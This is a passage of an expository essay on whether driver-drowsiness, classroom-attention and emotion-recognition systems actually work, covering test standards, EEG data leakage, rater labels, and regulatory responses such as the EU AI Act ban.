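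The rule is now spreading beyond Europe. The UN body that writes international vehicle regulations adopted a new regulation based on it, UNECE's *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System*, by 35 votes to none. It also adopted a companion regulation on visual distraction. According to UNECE's *Status and entry-into-force of UN Regulation proposals* (2026), both date from the March 2026 session and were due to take effect on 20 October. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 182*, a list of working documents, includes a paper Australia submitted months before the vote on "opportunities for improvement" in the next version of the drowsiness regulation.

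China's recommended national standard instead covers five visible behaviours: closed eyes, abnormal head posture, phone use, yawning and smoking. Systems are tested with a real driver and with a robot that has a moving face and hands. The robot performs the behaviours in a stationary vehicle under artificial sunlight, and the system must reach at least 95% detection and accuracy. The European Commission says in its recitals that a machine imitating human behaviour can't fully test a drowsiness detector. Both positions make sense, because a robot can't be sleepy but can yawn the same way every time, which makes the test of yawn detection very repeatable.

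### What Euro NCAP adds

Euro NCAP does give figures for false alarms. Carmakers care about its ratings because buyers see them, and driver monitoring is now worth up to 25 points, compared with 2 under the 2023 protocol. Its *Driver Monitoring Dossier Guidance* (2025) suggests the following performance:

| State | Share detected | False alerts per hour | Equivalent to one every |
|---|---|---|---|
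| Long distraction | 60–80% | 0.05 | 20 hours |
| Short distractions, phone use | 60% | 0.05 | 20 hours |
| Drowsiness | 40% | 0.5 | 2 hours |
| Microsleep | 40% | 0.01 | 100 hours |
| Sleep | 40% | 0.005 | 200 hours |
| Unresponsive driver | 60% | 0.001 | 1,000 hours |

The guidance states that the values are "indicative only and NOT a pass criteria". Manufacturers measure both rates and submit them in a dossier, and Euro NCAP's laboratories check a selection of the claims. Test drivers act out the states on a track, which works better for looking at a phone than for sleepiness.

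Some of the values are also too low for the suggested tests to confirm. The guidance suggests 30 to 100 hours of ordinary driving by day and the same at night, or at most 200 hours in total. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, a system that produced no false alerts in 200 hours could plausibly have a true rate as high as 0.015 an hour. That would confirm the value for distraction, but not those for microsleep, sleep or unresponsive drivers. Confirming a rate of 0.001 an hour would take about 3,000 hours without a false alert.

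Even a system that met the drowsiness values would mostly warn people who weren't drowsy. If a driver became drowsy 5 times in 100 hours of driving, the system would detect 2 of those episodes and produce about 50 false alerts, so roughly 4% of its warnings would be correct. For a night-shift lorry driver who became drowsy 50 times in 100 hours, it would detect 20 episodes and produce a similar number of false alerts. About 29% of its warnings would then be correct, which could make the system worth having in a lorry even if it were a nuisance in a family car.

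Deans and colleagues suggest a good reason for accepting such low detection rates, which is that drivers may turn off a system that warns too often. A detector that catches 40% of drowsy episodes and stays on is safer than one that catches 80% but soon gets turned off. Under the EU rule, drivers can't switch off the drowsiness monitoring itself, but manufacturers may let them silence the warnings until they next start the car.

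Euro NCAP's scoring also reduces the harm from mistakes. Only a quarter of the points for detecting drowsiness are for warning the driver. The rest are for intervention, such as making emergency braking and collision warnings react slightly earlier. An alert driver wrongly judged drowsy may never notice that the brakes were ready sooner, but for a driver who is drowsy, the extra fraction of a second could prevent a crash. When a driver looks at a mirror for too long, the protocol awards points only for this kind of intervention, not for a warning.

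### What Subaru owners noticed

*Subaru drivers' experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system* (Cox, Teoh and Cicchino, 2025) describes what it is like to live with such a system, which laboratory figures don't show. DriverFocus uses an infrared camera above the central screen to track the driver's head and eyes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American organisation that also rates cars, surveyed 3,475 owners in September 2024. It designed the questions with Subaru, which emailed invitations to 200,000 owners.

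Most respondents liked the system. About 87% drove with it on for most or all of their journeys, and 70% wanted it in their next vehicle. But only 1.7% of those invited completed the survey, and more than two thirds of respondents were over 60. Older people are less likely to drive while distracted or drowsy, so they may have received fewer alerts and had less reason to dislike the system.

Of the 1,163 people who had received a drowsiness alert in the previous month, 81% said they had been alerted at some point when they weren't drowsy, and 12% said they had been alerted when they were about to fall asleep. These are percentages of drivers, so they don't show what share of alerts were false. Some drivers may have been sleepier than they realised. The mildest alert is a message to take a break, so it can be correct long before the driver is about to fall asleep.

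The distraction alerts show that people disagree about what distraction is. Of the drivers who had received one, 43% said they hadn't been distracted on most or all of those occasions. Among those who had ever felt wrongly alerted, 52% said they had been changing lanes at the time, and 37% said they had been adjusting or looking at the navigation, radio or climate controls. Cox and colleagues say that most of the activities drivers listed are distractions, and they are surely right about the radio.

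Cox and colleagues' defence of the lane-change alerts is less convincing. DriverFocus pauses its distraction alerts when the indicator is on, so they attribute these alerts to drivers who failed to signal. That may explain why the alerts sounded, but if a driver looks over their shoulder before changing lanes, as a careful driver should, a distraction alert is wrong even if they didn't signal.

Euro NCAP's guidance has the same ambiguity. It defines a false distraction alert as one that doesn't fit the manufacturer's own definition of distraction, such as an alert while the driver is looking at the road ahead. A system could therefore meet the value of one false alert every 20 hours and still annoy drivers several times a day, as long as it was right about where they were looking.

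Only 9% of the Subaru owners recalled a time when the system could have alerted them but didn't. Cox and colleagues take this as a sign that the system misses little, but drivers are unlikely to notice a missed alert, because someone who daydreams for a minute and gets no alert has nothing to remember. In addition, 19% believed that an alert had helped them avoid a crash. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether they would have crashed without the alert.

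### Does it prevent crashes?

The best argument for driver monitoring is that its effect can be measured. Nobody can check a student's attention score against what the student is thinking, but insurers and the police count crashes. A monitoring system can therefore be judged by whether it reduces crashes, without anyone having to define attention. Carmakers and regulators also publish much more about their tests than BrainCo or Cogito did.

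It is still hard to find out which crashes inattention caused, because a crash seldom leaves evidence that the driver was drowsy. The European Commission estimates that fatigue is a factor in 10% to 25% of road crashes in the EU, while British police recorded it as a factor in only 3.3% of fatal collisions. The official US count for 2023 was 633 deaths involving a drowsy driver, but Cox and colleagues cite an estimate that the true number is about nine times higher.

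Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing all crashes in cars with and without the system, but they would need data on many crashes. Suppose fatigue plays a part in 10% of crashes, the system gives a warning before 40% of those, and half of the warned drivers stop in time. Total crashes would fall by 2%, and researchers would need about 20,000 crashes in each group to clearly distinguish a difference that small from chance. They would need fewer if they looked only at crashes in which a single car leaves the road, because drowsiness is more common in those. If fatigue played a part in 30% of them, about 2,200 in each group would be enough.

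Deans and colleagues interviewed suppliers and fleet operators, who said there was little published data on whether these systems reduce collisions or injuries, and that carmakers and fleets held most of the performance data. The evidence was thinnest for add-on systems, which many lorry fleets use. The review found no independent performance data for any of the products it examined.

The manufacturer Seeing Machines claims that its Guardian system reduces fatigue-related events by 93% and distracted driving by 68%, but it doesn't explain how it measured either. If it counted Guardian's own alerts, the figures are as circular as those from the NeuroPilot trial. One useful safeguard is that trained analysts watch each recorded incident before anyone contacts the fleet's manager. They can reject obvious mistakes, such as flagging a driver who scratched their face, but they still judge tiredness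 by how someone looks.

Published accuracy figures for research prototypes don't establish whether these systems detect inattention either. In a 2022 review by Albadawi and colleagues, which Deans and colleagues summarise, accuracy ranged from 72% to nearly 100% for camera-based systems and was as low as 62% for systems based on the vehicle's movements. Most of the figures came from laboratories, and many of the datasets used people who were acting, for example by yawning on request. Such datasets have the same weakness as the posed faces used to train emotion classifiers.

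American regulators have been more cautious than European ones. In January 2024, NHTSA took a first step towards requiring technology that detects impaired drivers, including drowsy and distracted ones. It said there was little data to show which combination of sensors, if any, would detect impairment more accurately. In a report to Congress that November, it gave no expected date for a final rule. It has commissioned research on how to test whether a system can identify drowsiness with few false alarms. The first trials in simulators and on tracks were due to begin in autumn 2024.

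Suppliers told Deans and colleagues that camera systems had got much better over the previous two or three years because of better lenses and sensors, far more training data, and partly because regulations and safety ratings gave carmakers a reason to invest. Infrared cameras work in the dark and through many sunglasses. Most suppliers considered visual distraction detection more mature than drowsiness detection. Better cameras should keep reducing errors caused by poor images, but a driver whose mind has wandered may still look attentive.

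## Why did weak validity go unnoticed?

Researchers and vendors usually reported an accuracy figure for these systems, and many of the figures were above 80%. Most of the figures look honest, but the tests behind them were bad at exposing a weak measure, and few of the people involved had much reason to run a stricter test.

### Checking opinions against opinions

Whitehill and colleagues trained an engagement detector on raters' opinions and tested it against more raters' opinions. They said openly that it measured how engaged students looked. Later datasets use similar labels. One of them, DAiSEE, contains 9,068 ten-second videos of students, each labeled by a vote of ten annotators, according to *Automatic Assessment of Students' Classroom Engagement with Bias Mitigated Multi-task Model* (2025). The votes are inconsistent enough to limit models' accuracy. *Vision Large Language Models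 Are Good Noise Handlers in Engagement Analysis* (2025) cites an advanced model that matched the labels less than 60% of the time when choosing among several levels of engagement.

Rules make raters more consistent. For *CMOSE* (2023), another engagement dataset, three experienced teachers listed behaviours to look for, such as active head movements and looking down. Seven labellers who used the list agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.84 (1 is perfect agreement). But if looking down counts against a student, all seven will rate a student taking notes as less engaged.

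Developers sometimes have a more direct label and set it aside. *Modeling emotion in complex stories* (2019) filmed people telling emotional stories and collected ratings from both the storytellers and observers. The rest of the paper leaves out the storytellers' ratings, on the grounds that a computer can only work from what an outsider perceives, which arguably makes perceived emotion the right goal. That does limit what the computer can use as input, but it doesn't determine what its output should be tested against. A doctor also works from what an outsider can perceive, and a diagnosis is still wrong if the patient doesn't have the disease. Observers' labels are nonetheless the more common choice in emotion recognition, according to *The Emotion-Memory Link* (2025).

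Testing a model only against observers' labels can hide a complete failure to predict what people feel. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* trained a speech model on observers' labels of podcasts, then tested it on monologues that both observers and the speakers themselves had rated. On how calm or excited the speakers were, the model's agreement with observers was 0.48, where 0 is none and 1 is perfect, but its agreement with the speakers was 0.03. A developer who had only the observers' labels would have seen a moderately good model. The failure wasn't specific to the model, since the observers' own labels didn't agree with the speakers' either (−0.04). Observers did better at judging how positive or negative the speakers felt (0.30).

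In a second dataset, speakers and observers agreed much more closely, at 0.56 for excitement and 0.78 for positive or negative feeling. But those speakers were acting, and they rated themselves after watching their own recordings. Someone watching a video of themselves is partly an observer too, so even a self-report isn't always an independent check.

Written text has the same problem. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, asked 123 people to submit their own social media posts and say which of 27 emotions they had expressed, if any. Other people then labelled the 729 posts. Their agreement with the writers, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion. Five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, came somewhat closer to the writers' answers, with an average F1 score of 0.40. The models generally agreed with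 one another more than the human annotators did. Newer models may do better, but a developer who replaced human raters with several models could easily mistake agreement between the models for accuracy.

### Recognising the recording instead of the state

A test can also be misleading when the labels are perfect. Suppose researchers record someone's EEG for a minute while the person is in one mental state. They cut the recording into 60 one-second pieces, train a model on 54 chosen at random and test it on the other six. Unless a test piece comes from the very start or end of the recording, there is a more than 99% chance that at least one of its neighbours was in the training set. EEG drifts slowly as electrodes settle and people shift in their seats, so neighbouring pieces look alike whatever the person is thinking. The model can therefore get the label right by matching a test piece to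 the recording it came from, without detecting the mental state. Researchers call this data leakage, because information about the test has leaked into the training.

Li, Johansen and colleagues (2018), in *Training on the test set?*, found this problem in a study that appeared to read from EEG which of 40 kinds of object a person was looking at. Its published accuracy was 82.9%, compared with 2.5% for guessing. The six participants had seen all 50 pictures of one kind in a single 25-second block, then all 50 of the next kind, and the test pictures came from the same blocks as the training pictures. When Li and colleagues tested the classifiers on a person left out of the training data, so that training and test data shared no blocks, accuracy fell to chance.

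That result has another possible explanation, since people's brains may respond differently to the same picture. Li, Johansen and colleagues therefore made new recordings of one volunteer, with the different kinds of picture mixed at random. Accuracy was again at chance. They then gave each mixed block a label unrelated to its pictures, and some classifiers predicted this label almost perfectly because they had learned to recognise the blocks.

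*Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020) disputed the critique, arguing that the drift matters over seconds rather than minutes and that mixing the pictures suppresses the brain responses a classifier needs. In its own version of the arbitrary-label test, accuracy rose by less than 10%, compared with about 50% in the critique.

In *Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) recorded EEG from ten watermelons, which have no brain activity, for more than an hour each. They labelled the recordings as if the watermelons had taken part in three well-known experiments. When pieces of the same stretch of recording appeared in both the training and test data, a simple neural network predicted the labels for picture category (89% accuracy),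 emotion (89%) and listening side (83%). The researchers also tested emotion and listening side with each stretch kept entirely in either the training or the test data, and accuracy dropped to chance.

The watermelon recordings show that leakage can produce an impressive result without any information about emotion, but they don't show that human EEG contains no such information. The researchers also reused recordings of people listening to speech, and their network picked the "right" one of 40 picture categories 70% of the time, although those people had seen none of the pictures.

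Attention research has made the same mistake. *CoupleFlow* (2026), which describes a system that uses EEG to identify which speaker someone is listening to, acknowledges that its team tested their earlier decoders on randomly chosen, overlapping windows. Listeners attended to the same side throughout each trial, so anything that identified the trial also identified the attended side.

*The Role of Review Process Failures in Affective State Estimation* (Khan, Sweet and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 101 papers that used DEAP, a popular public dataset for recognising emotion from EEG, and concluded that 88 contained at least one of four serious errors. In 58 of the papers, pieces of the same trial had probably been used for both training and testing. Some of these judgements rest on vague method sections, so the exact counts could be off. But the effect of splitting trials this way is easy to reproduce.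 When Khan and colleagues cut each trial into 60 pieces and divided the pieces at random between training and testing, accuracy rose from about 53% to nearly 100%. When they kept all the pieces of a trial together, accuracy stayed around 52% however finely they cut the trials.

### New people and new videos

Keeping each trial entirely in either the training or the test data doesn't help if the model can recognise the person. In *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024) trained a model to distinguish 49 people with Alzheimer's dementia from 49 people with milder memory complaints. It was 99.8% accurate when the training and test data included pieces of the same person's recording, but 53.0% accurate on new people, which is close to chance. Of 63 published studies that used similar methods to detect disorders, only 17 clearly avoided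 this problem.

Diagnosis is an extreme case, because each person has one label and recognising the person reveals it. *Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning* (Aggul, 2026) reports that accuracy for ADHD, using recordings of 121 children, fell from 95.6% to 61.0% once the test contained only new children. When Brookshire and colleagues trained a model to detect epileptic seizures, which come and go, accuracy fell only from 79.1% to 65.1% on new people. *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning* (Del Pup, Zanola and colleagues, 2025) also reports a much smaller drop for distinguishing left-hand from right-hand movements than for detecting disease. Attention comes and goes too, so studies of attention are probably less exposed to this leakage than studies of attention disorders.

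A small study of attention shows the difference between leakage and a real signal that varies from person to person. In *Generalizability of EEG-based Mental Attention Modeling with Multiple Cognitive Tasks*, Wai, Dou and Guan used a consumer headband to record EEG from ten adults, who alternated between tests of concentration and periods of looking slowly around the edge of the screen, which counted as inattention. On the best of three tests, models were 74.1% accurate when trained on a person's own data and 65.9% accurate when trained on data from the other nine people.

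The test on people's own data had already kept whole blocks apart, so block leakage can't explain the gap. More likely, part of what the model learned was specific to each person. Both figures are legitimate, but they suit different products. A headband that each buyer calibrates might approach 74%, while one that works straight out of the box would get closer to 66%, when guessing gives 50%. Researchers don't agree on which figure to report. *Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2025) found that 35.7% of the experiments it reviewed tested models on people they had trained on, and 45.2% used new people. Neither the 74% nor the 66% would show that the headband detects daydreaming, because the study didn't ask anyone to daydream.

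Even a test on new people can overstate a model's accuracy if they watch the same videos the model was trained on. In some popular datasets, the designers give each video one emotion label for all viewers. A model that recognises the video from a viewer's EEG therefore gets the label right whatever the viewer felt. Xu and Plataniotis (2026), in *How Much of Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition Is Stimulus Memorization?*, tested three published models on new people watching new videos. After a correction for quirks of the test, accuracy was 2 to 44 percentage points lower than with familiar videos. Without the correction, one model's accuracy at telling positive from negative videos fell from 82% on familiar videos to 61% on new ones.

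The correction dealt with another leak: the published procedure saved the version of each model that did best on the test data. Choosing a version this way inflates its score, even if every version is useless. If 20 models label the same 100 clips by guessing, the best of them will typically get about 59 right. When Xu and Plataniotis scrambled the training labels so that there was nothing to learn, the models still scored between 55% and 62%, where guessing would give 50%.

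Some results hold up under stricter tests. *A High-Density EEG Dataset for Stimulus-Driven Auditory Attention* (2026) used EEG to predict which of two sounds had caught a listener's attention. Accuracy was 68.4% with a random split of trials, and 68.2% and 68.3% with two splits designed to block shortcuts. This consistent 68% is better evidence than 95% from a single random split, although all three tests were within the same listeners and so don't show how well the method works on new people.

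### Averages and the people they hide

A good overall score can hide failures on the cases that matter most. *Supervised Contrastive Learning for Ordinal Engagement Measurement* (2025) reports that only 88 of the 1,784 clips in DAiSEE's test set show low or very low engagement. A program that labeled every clip as engaged would be 95% accurate but would miss all the disengaged students, the ones a teacher might want to help.

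The same arithmetic can hide poor accuracy for a small group of people. Suppose a classifier labels 90% of clips correctly for most pupils, but only 40% for the 1 pupil in 20 who can't easily look at the screen. Its overall accuracy is 87.5%, which doesn't reveal that it is usually wrong about one child in most classrooms.

A small test may not include anyone with a trait that confuses the system. The EU drowsiness rule lets a carmaker validate its system with 10 people. If such a trait affects 5% of drivers, about 60% of random groups of 10 will include nobody who has it. Some studies also leave out difficult cases on purpose. The classroom EEG study, for example, excluded pupils with learning difficulties.

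Labels can also be less accurate for some groups than for others. Li, Zhou and colleagues assigned each social media post to three annotators who shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and to three who differed on at least two of these. The matched annotators identified the writers' emotions slightly better, with an average F1 score of 0.32 against 0.28, though both scores are poor. If most of a dataset's raters come from one group, its labels will tend to be less accurate for everyone else, and testing against the same raters' labels can't reveal this.

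Discrimination audits don't necessarily catch weak validity either. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) point out that auditors of AI hiring tools mostly check the "four-fifths rule" and rarely mention whether the tool's predictions are valid. Under this rule, the rate at which a tool selects people from a protected group should be at least 80% of the rate for the most-selected group. A tool that picked candidates by lottery would normally pass, even though it couldn't predict who would do the job well.

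### Mistakes that nobody sees

A wrong attention score is harder to notice than a wrong weather forecast. If a forecaster predicts rain and the day stays dry, everyone can see the mistake, and the forecaster can use it to improve. When a pupil gets an attention score of 35, the teacher can't check it by looking inside the pupil's head, and the pupil may not remember what they were thinking about ten minutes ago.

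A useless score can even appear valid. Suppose the score is a random number between 0 and 100, and the software alerts the teacher whenever it falls below 20. The teacher speaks to the pupil, and the next score is higher 90% of the time, simply because an unusually low random number is usually followed by a higher one. To the teacher, it looks as though the alert was correct and the intervention worked. Statisticians call this effect regression to the mean, and it would also mislead a call centre supervisor who coached agents after their worst scores.

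Researchers rarely work in conditions where they would notice such problems. Khan and colleagues cite an analysis of studies from 2019 to 2023 on systems that recognise emotion from brain signals, in which fewer than 5% explicitly focused on classifying emotions live. The rest of the field mostly works with finished recordings, where every moment already has a label and answers can be scored automatically. A live system would at least have to cope with loose electrodes and people who respond to it, but it still wouldn't come with correct labels to check its answers against.

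Feedback can be very slow even when someone can establish the truth. Raji and colleagues describe MIDAS, an algorithm that wrongly flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud in Michigan. One man, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. Benefit claims leave records that can prove someone innocent, but a pupil whom a headband wrongly marked as distracted last Tuesday has no such evidence.

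### Who wanted to know?

The company that sells a monitoring system usually runs the tests or supplies the case study, as carmakers do for drowsiness warnings and Cogito did for its call centre software. Misleading results needn't involve dishonesty. Imagine a headband company that tests its product on new people and reports 66% accuracy, while a competitor reports 95% from a random split of its data. A buyer who doesn't know how the tests differ will choose the competitor, so the first company loses sales because it used a stricter test.

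Academic researchers face a similar problem, because a sound result of 60% looks like a failure beside a 95% inflated by data leakage. They also choose which earlier results to compare with their own. Among 21 comparable papers with tables of earlier results, Khan and colleagues found that only 4 listed a result better than their own, while 13 left out at least three better results that had already been published. Only 8 of the 101 papers linked to code or models, so outsiders would have struggled to find the errors by rerunning the work.

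A buyer may benefit from a score even if it is wrong. It immediately gives a call centre manager a way to rank agents, or a school something modern to show visitors. Doubting the score would also mean doubting the decision to buy the product. Raji and colleagues report an extreme case in which New York's transport authority went ahead with face recognition after a pilot with a reported error rate of 100%.

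That example comes from a study by Raji and colleagues of AI products that don't work as claimed. They sorted 283 failures from 2012 to 2021, recorded by journalists and others, by cause. Some systems were built for impossible tasks, and others had engineering faults, broke down after deployment or never had the abilities their sellers described. The collection contains only reported failures, so it can't show how common failure is. It probably underrepresents attention and emotion monitoring, because mistakes there are hard to see.

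Their most useful observation is that people who worry about AI often assume it works. Someone who warns that emotion recognition will let employers read workers' minds is repeating the seller's own claim, and a company can tolerate that kind of criticism.

I would not follow them all the way, however.

 

Raji and colleagues discuss emotion detection among conceptually impossible tasks, where the data have no plausible connection to what the system is said to predict. The evidence on faces and EEG suggests a weak connection rather than none. The difference matters because a seller can refute a charge of impossibility with any result slightly better than chance.

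### Did specialists already know?

Perhaps the weaknesses didn't go unnoticed at all, and specialists published warnings that buyers ignored. The dates give this explanation some support:

| Weakness | Published warning | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring mental states from bodily signals | 1990, by Cacioppo and Tassinary | Jinhua headbands, late 2018 |
| Voice-based lie detection fitted to its own test data | 2003, in research for the US Department of Defense | British benefit trials, from 2007 |
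| Block leakage in EEG decoding | December 2018, by Li, Johansen and colleagues | Jinhua headbands, late 2018 |
| Immature drowsiness detection | 2021, in the EU regulation itself | New car models, from July 2022 |

The explanation that people overlooked existing evidence fits the lie detector best. A warning about Nemesysco's software was four years old when the British trials began, yet the department's evaluators never considered whether the technology worked. The explanation also fits emotion recognition fairly well. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* cites studies from 2008 and 2009 that had already compared the emotions speakers felt with those that listeners perceived.

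Drowsiness warnings are different, because the European Commission openly acknowledged the weakness and set a low pass mark on purpose.

For EEG, the explanation mostly fails. The critique of block designs appeared only around the time the headbands reached Jinhua, and it concerned pictures rather than attention. There were more general warnings, and *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) lists papers that found leakage and related errors in neuroimaging as early as 2014. But specialists seem not to have absorbed the lesson. Of the papers Khan and colleagues reviewed, all published between 2017 and 2023, 87% had serious errors. A school official who looked up the research would have found many high accuracy figures in peer-reviewed papers.

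Some specialists knew about leakage while many of their colleagues kept making the mistake, and some still do. *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (September 2026) still describes leakage as a major source of overoptimistic results. Policymakers have begun to pay attention to the broader problem. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reprinted the list of failure types that Raji and colleagues had drawn up two years earlier.

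## What ended the deployments that ended?

Public protest ended the use of headbands in Jinhua, but Britain's Department for Work and Pensions gave up voice risk analysis mainly because the results were inconsistent.

HireVue and Microsoft fall in between. Each withdrew a product that analysed faces, citing both weak evidence for it and public unease.

### HireVue and the job interview

The American company HireVue sells software that records job applicants answering set questions and can score their answers automatically. Until 2020, the scores were based partly on facial movements such as smiling or furrowing the brow. In 2019, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, complained about HireVue to the US Federal Trade Commission. According to EPIC's *Consumer Cases*, HireVue claimed to collect "tens of thousands" of biometric data points from interviews, including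 candidates' intonation and emotions. EPIC argued that the tools were unproven, invasive and prone to bias.

In January 2021, HireVue (2021) announced that it had removed visual analysis from all new assessments in early 2020. It explained that software had become much better at analysing language, so analysing faces no longer added much. In *Industry leadership* (Zuloaga, 2021), the company's chief data scientist wrote that for most jobs, visual analysis correlated far less with job performance than other parts of the assessment did.

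Zuloaga told Fortune that nonverbal data usually contributed about 0.25% of a model's predictive power, and 4% for jobs with a lot of customer contact (Kahn, 2021, *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*). If a model explained 20% of the variation in job performance, and these figures are shares of that 20%, nonverbal data would account for 0.05 percentage points in most jobs and 0.8 in customer-facing ones.

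HireVue found that faces were redundant for predicting job performance, which leaves open whether they revealed anything about a candidate's emotions or personality. According to SHRM's *HireVue discontinues facial analysis screening*, Zuloaga also said that what people say and what their faces do often align closely. When two measures overlap that much, the second adds almost nothing, even if it is accurate.

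Kevin Parker, the chief executive, acknowledged that public concern had also influenced the decision. He told SHRM, an American association for human resources staff, that the visual analysis "wasn't worth the concern it was causing people". The company could also drop it easily, because language analysis could replace it and only about 20% of customers used automated scoring.

HireVue's treatment of voices suggests that protest was the deciding factor in its decision to drop facial analysis. In February 2021, its model still used pauses and tone of voice, which Zuloaga described as small factors that the company was reviewing for bias. If a small contribution had been reason enough to drop a signal, HireVue would probably have dropped tone of voice at the same time as facial analysis, but tone of voice had attracted less attention. HireVue did eventually drop it, and *Our science* now says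 that the company scores only the transcript of a candidate's speech.

The company announced the change together with an outside audit. The audit examined the fairness of one type of assessment, for people early in their careers, and is not evidence of validity. The auditors found that candidates from minorities were more likely to give very short answers, which were hard for the software to score, and recommended checking for bias against different accents. Some of the same questions therefore remain when software scores words instead of faces.

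### What Microsoft retired and what it kept

Microsoft (2022) announced on 21 June that it would retire emotion inference from Azure Face, a service that lets software developers analyse pictures of faces. It closed the feature to new customers that day and gave existing customers until 30 June 2023 to stop using it.

Microsoft cited experts who had raised concerns about privacy, the lack of scientific consensus on what "emotions" are, and the difficulty of generalising from faces across regions, demographic groups and uses. This differed considerably from its earlier claim that facial expressions of emotion are universal.

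But weak validity can't explain the whole decision. Microsoft also retired the labels for gender, age, smiles, facial hair, hair and makeup, and scientists don't dispute whether a person in a photograph has a beard. Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* gives one reason that applies to all the labels, which is that customers could misuse them to stereotype people, discriminate against them or unfairly deny them services. In VentureBeat's *AI Weekly*, the Gartner analyst Annette Zimmermann similarly suggested that Microsoft acted because it may have had no control over how customers used the technology.

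Protest probably contributed too, though its effect is harder to trace. Earlier that year, the privacy group Fight for the Future had campaigned against emotion features that Zoom was considering for its video calls, according to SiliconANGLE (2022). No law seems to have forced Microsoft's decision, since the company complained that laws were lagging behind AI.

Microsoft kept the retired capabilities for "controlled accessibility scenarios", including Seeing AI, its app for blind people. This exception can be defended because a blind user may want to know how someone's face looks to other people, and these classifiers can predict that better than they can predict what the person feels.

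Developers could also still use facial landmarks and head pose without applying for access. Landmarks are an early step in emotion recognition, so a determined customer could still train their own emotion classifier. Emotional AI Lab's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"* points out that the retirement applied only to Azure Face, and that Microsoft promised only to "carefully analyze" other systems that infer emotion.

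### A British warning

Four months later, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), criticised the technology more strongly than Microsoft had. The ICO (2022) told organisations to assess the risks before using technology that infers emotions from signals such as gaze, facial movements, heartbeats or skin moisture. Its deputy commissioner, Stephen Bonner, said these products "may not work yet, or indeed ever." Biometric Update's *UK regulator warns firms off AI emotional analysis* reports that Bonner also called the field "pseudoscientific" and that firms that ignored the warning could face fines.

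The ICO treated accuracy as a legal matter, because a wrong inference about someone can lead to discrimination. Bonner said the office had yet to see an emotion product that satisfied data protection requirements. But the ICO did not ban anything or name any product in its warning. It left room for systems that are "fully functional, accountable and backed by science", so a company with good enough evidence could in principle satisfy it.

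### The European ban

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act has prohibited the use of AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies to the employers and schools that use such systems and to the companies that sell them for this purpose.

The law's explanatory text (Recital 44) lists the main shortcomings of these systems as "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability". Those are three of the four criteria that Barrett and colleagues used in their review of facial expressions. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) cite an article about that review, so the research seems to have reached the lawmakers. The recital also gives reasons unrelated to accuracy, namely that the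 systems can be intrusive and that workers and students have less power than the people monitoring them.

The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. They limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, which they define broadly enough to include voice, typing patterns, eye movements and EEG. The ban doesn't cover inferring emotion from written text, or detecting a smile without concluding that the person is happy.

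These examples from the guidelines show where the European Commission draws the line:

| Setting | Banned | Outside the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Call centre | Tracking agents' emotions by voice or webcam | Tracking callers' emotions |
| School or university | Inferring students' interest and attention | Tracking where students look during an online exam |
| Language-learning app | Emotion recognition in an app that a school requires | The same app when someone uses it independently |
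| Work with vehicles or dangerous machines | Using stress or concentration data to assess performance | Detecting a driver's fatigue |

A call centre may also use emotion recognition to train its agents, provided the results don't reach human resources staff or affect anyone's assessment or promotion. Software that counts interruptions would probably be legal too. But a score for agents' well-being, like the one Cogito advertised, would be hard to defend if it infers emotions from their voices. Under the guidelines, the medical exception doesn't cover monitoring general stress or detecting burnout, and therapeutic uses require an approved medical device. The safety exception covers threats to life and health, but not theft or fraud.

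The ban also covers recruitment, so an employer in the EU couldn't use software that infers applicants' emotions from their faces. HireVue's current method seems to fall outside the ban because it assesses the content of a transcript.

The rule on students' attention is less secure than the rest, because attention isn't obviously an emotion. The guidelines say that "emotions or intentions" should be read broadly, and Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, agrees. Its *Prohibited practices* lists AI that monitors the attention of students or teachers. But fatigue counts as a physical state, so drowsiness monitoring doesn't need the safety exception. A company selling headbands to schools could argue in court that attention, like sleepiness, isn't an emotion.

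In the exam example, the law lets a school record a proxy signal but bars it from using software to infer an emotional state from that signal. The software may report that a student looked away from the screen 14 times, but not that the student was anxious. A teacher reading the report can still infer anxiety, and may well be wrong.

### Enforcement and amendment in 2026

Denmark has started to check compliance. Its digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, enforces the emotion ban and several others there, and tells employers and schools in *Forbudt brug af AI* that AI can't reliably infer people's feelings. In September, the agency announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had completed its first inspections for banned AI practices, in industries including telemarketing. Telemarketing is an obvious place to look for voice-based emotion scores, but the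 agency also enforces the ban on manipulative AI, so the inspections aren't necessarily evidence that sellers were scoring voices.

Vendors seem to have been slow to comply. In April, 14 months after the ban began, Scott (2026) complained in *EU AI Act Shock* that companies were still selling dashboards that judge call-centre agents' emotional state from their voices. The article is a trade-press opinion piece and doesn't measure how many call centres use the dashboards.

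The 2026 additions to Article 5 concern a different problem. Since 2 December, the article has also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

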